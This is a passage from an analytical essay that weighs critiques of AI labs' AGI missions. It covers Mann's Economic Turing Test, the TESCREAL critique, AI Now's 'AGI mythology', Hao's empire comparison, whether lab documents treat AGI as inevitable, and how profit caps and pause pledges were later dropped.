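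Another trap is to treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence as an example. The Charter's emphasis on "economically valuable work" is their example of a goal that people may adopt because of incentives, without a good scientific or social reason.

Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job so well that an employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived when AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. A job that pays $200,000 a year would then count as much as five that pay $40,000, so replacing one surgeon could bring AI closer to the goal than replacing four care workers.

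Mann's test is clearer than the Charter because it specifies how to weight jobs. Any definition based on work involves a value judgement, since even counting every job equally is one. The more persuasive complaint is that a company can make that judgement for everyone and present it as a fact about intelligence. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions "very clearly political instruments", since they influence what outsiders measure and which problems a company can put off.

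Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more of the people whom AI will affect. They take seriously the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, and praise DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI for separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risk. But they think many people like AGI precisely because it unites the field behind one aim, and that the term would keep its utopian associations however carefully anyone defined it.

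They are less convincing when they say the reported $100 billion profit test "helps guide the engineering decisions of OpenAI". They offer no evidence of this, and the figure was the total that OpenAI's early investors could receive. The test could have affected when OpenAI declared AGI without affecting what its engineers built.

### The ideology behind the aim, and the power it brings

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres link the wish to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, the pursuit of human improvement through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They trace the values behind these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the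 systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

Some of this history is easy to confirm. DeepMind made its first public appearance at a conference for people who expected an intelligence explosion, and Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, was an early transhumanist. But an idea's origins don't show what its present supporters believe. Establishing that eugenic attitudes affect the labs' work would require evidence from their decisions, such as whose complaints they ignore or which languages and dialects their models handle badly, and would require ruling out more ordinary causes such as cost.

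Gebru and Torres also say that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". This claim is easier to test against the documents, and the results differ by company. In OpenAI's restructuring, the phrase "benefits all of humanity" gave two attorneys general a reason to intervene. But Google DeepMind's similar phrase has no legal force, and such language can help a company escape scrutiny when no legal duty goes with it.

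Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for well-defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures, instead of a system meant to do everything. Anthropic's capability thresholds are a small step in this direction because each covers a specific danger, but the models it tests against them are still general.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is more concerned with how AGI affects public decisions. The New York research group calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use on the grounds that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, it makes sense to build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Almost any present harm looks small compared with a benefit that has no stated limit. AI Now adds that the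 people who bear the harm also lose influence, since nurses and teachers appear in such forecasts as people AI will affect, but rarely as experts on their own work.

According to Prometheus Root's *Empire of AI*, a summary of the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book, seven years of reporting led Hao to compare OpenAI with the colonial trading companies. In Hao's account, OpenAI takes other people's data, water and electricity, relies on cheap labour in places such as Nairobi, and justifies this with a civilising mission to build AGI for humanity. Hao also argues that the mission is so vague that OpenAI's leaders can reinterpret it to gather talent, money and resources however they like. In an interview reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI functions as modern empire, not company, says investigative journalist*, Hao called belief in imminent, beneficial AGI a "quasi religious ideology".

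OpenAI's early history supports the point about talent. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hao said that Altman could not outspend Google and so chose a nonprofit with "a really compelling mission". Elon Musk had described the founding announcement's purpose in much the same way. A mission can be both sincere and useful for recruitment, as it is for most charities.

OpenAI's record also supports Hao's argument about vagueness. The company went from sharing its research to keeping GPT-4's design secret while claiming to pursue the same mission. The comparison with empires is weaker, because colonial trading companies had armies and legal monopolies, while OpenAI's customers and most of its suppliers can do business with other companies.

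### Do the documents present AGI as inevitable?

AI Now says that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI, and Barkett found the same message in the two essays. It also appears in some of the labs' more formal documents, but not all. The least fatalistic, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers never building AGI. It accepts that this would prevent the harms but rejects the option because people would lose "the massive benefits that AGI can bring".

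| Text | Relevant wording | How it treats AGI's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 2015 | Hard to predict "when" human-level AI will come within reach | Expected, at an unknown date |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI "will attempt" to build AGI; the timeline "remains uncertain" | Expected, though perhaps from another developer |
| Microsoft's contract, 2019 | Certain rights depend on AGI | Possible |
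| Anthropic's certificate | "Advanced AI" | Does not mention it |
| Anthropic's *Core views*, 2023 | The whole outlook may be "completely wrongheaded" | Likely enough to prepare for |
| Google DeepMind's safety paper, 2025 | Harms would not occur "if AGI was never built" | A choice |
| Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* | "Both turbulent and inevitable" | Inevitable |

Only Amodei's essay calls the transition inevitable. The Charter comes fairly close, because a promise to ensure that AGI benefits everyone leaves little room for a decision not to build it. The contract had to allow for the possibility that AGI would be built and the possibility that it wouldn't. If Microsoft and OpenAI had been sure when AGI would arrive, they could have written a date instead, as they did for the revenue share in 2026. AI Now's criticism therefore applies better to leaders' essays and the broad mission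 than to the clauses that allocated money.

AI Now also criticises the narrower claim that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will", which has more support in the documents. Altman used this reasoning when he first proposed a laboratory to Musk in May 2015. The Charter's promise to help a rival assumes that a rival may succeed. Anthropic made a version of the argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

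This belief works partly like the rumour in Merton's example of a bank run. Google's work on AGI was a reason to found OpenAI, former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and each company can now point to the others as proof that stopping alone would be useless. Each may be right, just as one depositor who leaves money in the bank won't stop the run. Merton's bank could have survived if the depositors had trusted each other to wait, or if a government had guaranteed their savings. The laboratories' recent calls for shared limits are at least consistent with this, since such limits would be pointless if they thought the race could not be slowed.

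### Belief, progress and real constraints

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) analyses statements by AI leaders and describes AGI as "deep hype", a promise so vast and distant that nobody can check it. On this account, forecasts of when AGI will arrive often shift with funding rounds and competition. The labs' defenders can answer that the founders wrote about AGI because they expected it.

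One of the paper's own examples suggests that the belief in AGI is real. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in December 2025 he still gave his minimal version of it the same odds, after DeepMind had been sold, merged and reorganised. Private messages also point to real belief. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated the cost of the hardware for AGI in an email to colleagues that was not meant for the public. *Taking the AGI pill* (Carrigan 2025) quotes Altman describing OpenAI's staff as "really grappling with this" years before most other people did. Altman had an interest in describing them that way, so the emails and Legg's steady forecast are better evidence.

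If the labs were sincere about AGI, it wasn't only a marketing term. But the arguments made by Barkett and by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would apply equally to people who believed every word, as American officials in the 1950s presumably believed in nuclear power.

Progress since 2025 counts more strongly against critics who doubted AGI was feasible. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that there was "no evidence" that the promised transformation was achievable. AI Now cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. By November 2026 the best AI agent could match professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from almost none in October 2025. The survey's respondents may still have been right, because developers have changed their methods as well as scaling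 them up. But it is no longer reasonable to treat AGI as a fiction with little connection to what the technology can do.

A sociologist of expectations could reply that the progress supports the theory, since belief in AGI raised the money that paid for it. That is probably true, but money and belief are not enough to produce progress. AI Now's history includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly from fear of Japanese competition. The program made ambitious promises and failed by its own standards. The labs' expectations could attract investment in 2019, but the models would still have failed if the methods had been wrong.

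Defenders of the labs can also point out that the missions restricted money and control, which publicity does not do. OpenAI's profit cap limited what investors could earn, and the AGI clause was important enough for Microsoft to negotiate over it repeatedly. Because the mission belonged to a charity, OpenAI could not simply give its business to investors in the 2025 restructuring, and an investment bank advised a state on what the charity's stake was worth.

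Critics can answer that many of these restrictions disappeared once they looked likely to become expensive. The profit caps and the AGI revenue terms were both gone by the end of April 2026, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, which it could do without anyone's consent. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI lasted longer because the attorneys general, who had no investment to protect, could have gone to court to defend it.
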